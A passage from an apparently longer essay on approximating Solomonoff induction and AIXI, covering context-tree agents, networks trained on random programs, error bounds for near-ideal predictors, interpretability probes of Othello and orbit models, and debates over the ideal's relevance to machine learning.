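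The agent's context includes past actions as well as past percepts. To plan, it samples futures instead of going through all of them. It picks an action, draws a percept at random using the mixture's probabilities, picks another action, and continues to the horizon. Then it records the total reward and starts again, favouring actions that have done well so far but still sometimes trying neglected ones. When its time is up, it takes the action with the best average. The amount of computation depends on how many futures it samples, so it avoids the exponential computation that AIXI's full planning formula requires.

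The agent learned several small games without being told the rules, including tic-tac-toe, a simplified poker, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a predictable habit. It played the simplest ones about as well as possible. Its hardest test was a version of Pac-Man in which it could sense only its surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, when they are worth points. The result is modest by today's standards, and the design does not scale well. The trees depend mostly on recent bits, so they are poor at connecting two events separated by a lot of noise. The planner also needs to try every action at least once, which is impractical when there are millions.

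This model is easy to read, unlike a Turing machine's tape. The programmers chose the format of the percepts, so they know what each branch refers to. A path through a Pac-Man tree might mean "a ghost was visible to the left, the agent moved left, and a large penalty followed nine times out of ten".

But nothing in the tree represents the ghost itself. When a ghost goes behind a wall, the only trace of it is an old bit meaning "ghost visible to the left", and even that is lost once it is further back than the tree reaches. An agent of this kind in the room with the drawer might learn that opening the drawer is usually followed by a picture of a ring. We could read that rule, but we couldn't use it to count the rings in closed drawers, because the model has no variable for what is in them. Any goal we wrote in the model's terms would again be a goal about percepts. To be inspectable, a world-model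 has to represent hidden objects as well as be readable.

### Networks trained on random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to get closer to the full mixture by training neural networks on the outputs of random programs. Two of the three earlier programs for 010101 show why this might work. If we choose programs by tossing coins, "alternate forever" comes up 64 times as often as "alternate for six bits, then print ones". So 64 out of 65 training sequences from these two programs continue 010101 with a 0. A network trained to predict the next bit has the lowest average log loss if it gives 0 a probability of 64/65, which is also the mixture's prediction. The network does this without seeing the programs or calculating their weights.

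The programs in the experiment were written in a language with seven instructions. Each ran for 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells and could print up to 256 symbols from an alphabet of 17. Most random programs print nothing interesting, so the researchers made promising instructions more likely, which made interesting programs 137 times as common. They prove that, under mild conditions, a change like this still gives a universal mixture, but for a different universal machine.

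They trained five types of network in three sizes, each on 64 million sequences. The true mixture is uncomputable, so they used the programs that had produced the test sequences to calculate a rough upper limit on the mixture's loss. All the networks had a loss below this limit, though they had not seen those programs. Larger networks did better than smaller ones, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict.

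Context trees allowed a stricter test, because the best possible predictor for them is known. The largest transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, matched it almost exactly on sequences of the length used in training. On sequences four times as long, the transformers did badly, while an older type of network called an LSTM did much better. A general rule, such as printing 01 forever, applies at any length, so these transformers had not learned the general rule. The transformers trained on random programs also did slightly better than chance on fifteen algorithmic tasks such as arithmetic and reversing strings. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their networks share the universality of the ideal.

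Ebtekar and colleagues mention a 2026 system by Cowsik and colleagues that extends the method by evolving the generator of random programs along with the network. They also add to the doubts, arguing that training data alone can't settle how new sequences continue, so something in the network or its training must already favour the right continuations.

In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) calculated how much extra prediction error a network can make when it comes very close to the ideal but does not reach it. If a predictor's total log loss is on average η bits worse than the mixture's, its extra prediction error is on the order of η when the test environments are as common as they were in training. But for a single environment with weight w, the extra error can be as large as η/w, up to a constant factor.

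Their proof shows how this happens. It starts with an opening to which the mixture assigns a very low probability, say 2^(−30). It then changes a perfect copy of the mixture so that after this opening the copy guesses the next N bits by tossing a coin. Each guess adds at most 1 bit of loss, and only when the opening occurs, so the average loss rises by at most N × 2^(−30) bits. If η is 0.01, N can be more than ten million. In an environment that always starts with this opening, the changed copy would guess at random for ten million bits, even though its average loss had hardly changed.

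Ordinary use may never reveal such a flaw, but an agent that searches for the plan with the highest predicted score tends to examine exactly these unusual cases. Li and Teng recommend adding more training data for important but rare cases. Their bound supports this, since the extra error grows in proportion to how much more common a case is in use than it was in training. Following the recommendation requires someone to know which rare cases matter.

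A network blends everything it has learned into one set of numbers, so it is harder to take apart than a list of separate programs. But those numbers have a fixed layout, so an analyst who learned to read part of a network could reuse that knowledge.

*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) explains how to predict sequences efficiently in Solomonoff's style, assuming we can feasibly estimate the length of the shortest program that prints a given string within a time limit. Because each estimate is just a number, a predictor could compare the estimates for different continuations without producing any of the programs. It might then have no explicit world-model to inspect.

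### What researchers have found inside trained networks

An experiment with the board game Othello provides good evidence that a network trained only to predict can represent the hidden state behind its data. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of legal moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. The best probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 25% for probes on an untrained network.

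A probe might pick up information that the network doesn't use, so the researchers also intervened. They changed the network's internal activity so that the probe's output would show a different disc on one square, then checked whether the network predicted the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Its list of moves had an average of 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it. The network therefore passed the test proposed earlier for the ring in the drawer.

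In 2025, Anthropic researchers did something similar with a full-sized language model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found internal activity that represented Texas. They replaced it with the corresponding activity for California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. They reported that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

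Results for planetary orbits are less encouraging. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits, given as sequences of 1,000 positions. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems absent from its training data. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the force on a planet at each point. A network that had already learned Newton's laws should need few examples for this, but the forces it predicted were badly wrong. The formula that best described them made no physical sense and changed depending on which solar systems were tested. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the forces failed to emerge even with 20 billion tokens of training data, and looks for the reason in the network's inductive biases, the kinds of pattern it tends to learn first.

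Vafa and colleagues call their test an *inductive bias probe*. It never looks at internal activity. It trains the network on many small, artificial tasks whose answers depend only on the true state of the world, and then checks two things:

- If two inputs lead to the same state, such as two orders of moves that give the same Othello board, does the network treat them alike?
- If two inputs lead to different states, does it usually treat them differently?

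A network that always gives the same answer passes the first check and fails the second, so both are needed. On Othello, the tested networks tended to group different boards together when the same moves were legal next.

This result is compatible with the earlier one because the two experiments measured different things. Li and colleagues showed that information about the board is present in the network and affects its predicted moves. Vafa and colleagues showed that a network learning a new task may not build on that information. Both findings matter to someone who wants to attach a goal to the board. A decoder could find the discs, but training the network on a few labelled examples might still teach it something about legal moves instead of the board.

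The orbits are weaker evidence against hidden objects than they first appear. The simulated planets do not pull on one another, so each follows a simple ellipse. A network can predict such orbits without any concept of force, as Johannes Kepler could, and modeling forces would not improve its predictions on this data. Brute-force induction would likewise keep a program that computes ellipses, and might give it more weight than one that models forces.

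The successful experiments also had help that the diamond problem doesn't allow. Li and colleagues knew the rules of Othello and could label every square of every board. Even so, Vafa and colleagues mention later work in which probes gave different results depending on whether discs were labeled as black and white or as the current player's and the opponent's. Language models learn from text in which people have already named states and capitals. Researchers can sometimes recover representations from trained networks and confirm them by intervening. But these experiments started from a list of things to look for, and they don't provide a method that would work on a model whose ontology nobody knows.

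### Is the ideal relevant to machine learning?

Sterkenburg doubts that it means much to call today's networks rough versions of Solomonoff's predictor, a comparison that might let us learn something about networks from theorems about the predictor. For any predictor that a computer can run, one can define a universal machine and a set of limits that make it an approximation of Solomonoff's. Every learning method ever built is therefore such an approximation, including the bad ones, so calling a network one doesn't distinguish it from other methods.

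Sterkenburg also finds little practical advice in the theory. It leaves the choice of machine open and doesn't show which of two approximations will work better in the near future. No computable approximation keeps the ideal's guarantee. The remaining advice is roughly to consider as many hypotheses as possible, and Sterkenburg questions whether that required so much mathematics.

Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 study in which Mingard and colleagues chose the weights of neural networks at random and recorded which functions the networks computed. Simple functions came up far more often than complicated ones, where "simple" meant that a standard compression method could shorten their descriptions. They saw a resemblance to the simplicity prior. Sterkenburg accepts the finding but not the comparison, because the preference is for one particular kind of simplicity, as it must be in any computable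 method. The useful question is which kinds of data that preference suits.

Ebtekar and colleagues are more hopeful. They cite a proof that in wide networks, an unusually large share of the possible weight settings produces functions that much narrower networks could also compute. Small networks are not the same as short programs, but the two are related. They admit that nobody knows whether this bias extends to short programs in general, or how practical training affects it. They recommend using the ideal as a baseline, so researchers can measure where real systems depart from it and ask why.

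Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Hutter and Legg, use AIXI as an upper limit on intelligence. Legg and Hutter had earlier defined an agent's intelligence as its expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. No agent can score higher than AIXI by that definition, so today's systems fall somewhere below it on the same scale. The report also sketches how current methods might move closer to AIXI. Training on huge amounts of varied data resembles universal prediction, and adding search and planning resembles the rest of AIXI's formula.

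They describe the argument as neither complete nor conclusive, and say that theory of this kind has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI. They compare it to thermodynamics, which does not tell an engineer how to build a modern engine. They grant that the choice of universal machine may matter in practice, and that an average over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for our own. The theory has still had some influence on the people who build AI. According to Soares, the founders of DeepMind counted the completion of Legg's thesis on universal intelligence among four signs that the time had come to work on general AI.

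Sterkenburg has the stronger argument about explanation. The ideal sets a limit on how well any agent could do by one particular measure, but we can't infer from that limit what a given network has learned or why it works. This criticism doesn't defeat the concern about diamonds, which applies to any learner that its designers select only for its predictions, whether or not it resembles AIXI. Brute-force induction uses the simplicity prior to choose between models that predict equally well. Which of those models a neural network learns depends instead on its architecture, its training method and the human origin of much of its data. These may lead to human-readable models more often than a search through all programs would.
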